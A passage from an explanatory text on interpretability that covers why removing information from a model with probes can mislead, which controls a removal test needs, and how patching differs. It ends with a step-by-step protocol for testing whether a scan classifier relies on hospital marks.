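If removing information from a model has no effect, the model may still use that information, because another copy may remain. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a network that stores y twice, as (y, y), with a probe that reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second copy, and so can the rest of the network. In small trained models, a new probe trained after the old probe's direction was deleted was as accurate as the old one in every case Jiang checked. Two pretrained models turned out to need information that had seemed unused. When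 Jiang deleted directions until linear probes failed, the models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with under 3% for random deletions of the same size.

A removal test therefore needs at least two checks. A new probe must fail to find the information after the removal, and a random removal of equal size must reduce performance less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a further check, that restoring the information should restore performance. Its two methods aim to remove the information more precisely. All these methods remove only what a linear probe can detect, so a network could still use the same information in a nonlinear form.

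Even thoroughly removing information from a model may not clearly show whether the model relies on it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found accurate probes in two models that handle text and images. In Chameleon-7B, changing a single direction had the expected selective effect. In BAGEL, changing one direction or 16 did not, which the paper attributes to the information being entangled with the model's general abilities.

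Patching copies some of the model's activations on one input into its run on another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that patching shows whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, while removing the information shows whether the output depends on it.

### A protocol for a suspected spurious feature

Suppose we suspect that a network predicts disease partly from the marks that the two hospitals in the earlier example print on their scans.

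1. Decide in advance what counts as an effect, for example a change of more than 0.05 in the predicted probability.
2. Draw 1,000 scans that the network was not trained on, one per patient. Replace each hospital's mark with the other's and leave every other pixel as it was.
3. As a control, erase and redraw the original mark with the same software.
4. Compare the two counts. If swapping the marks has an effect on 380 scans and redrawing them has an effect on 4, the network uses the marks, and swapping them matters for roughly 35% to 41% of such scans. If swapping has no effect on any scan, it matters for at most 0.3% of them.
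5. Whatever the result, swap the marks together with other signs of the hospital, such as the border and the contrast typical of its scanner. If only the combined change has an effect, removing the marks from the training images will not solve the problem.
6. If the network uses the marks, measure its errors on scans where they no longer indicate the risk of disease, ideally from a third hospital. The swap shows that the network relies on the marks, but only its errors on such scans show how much harm this does.
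7. Repeat the test after any retraining, because an equally accurate new network may rely on different features.
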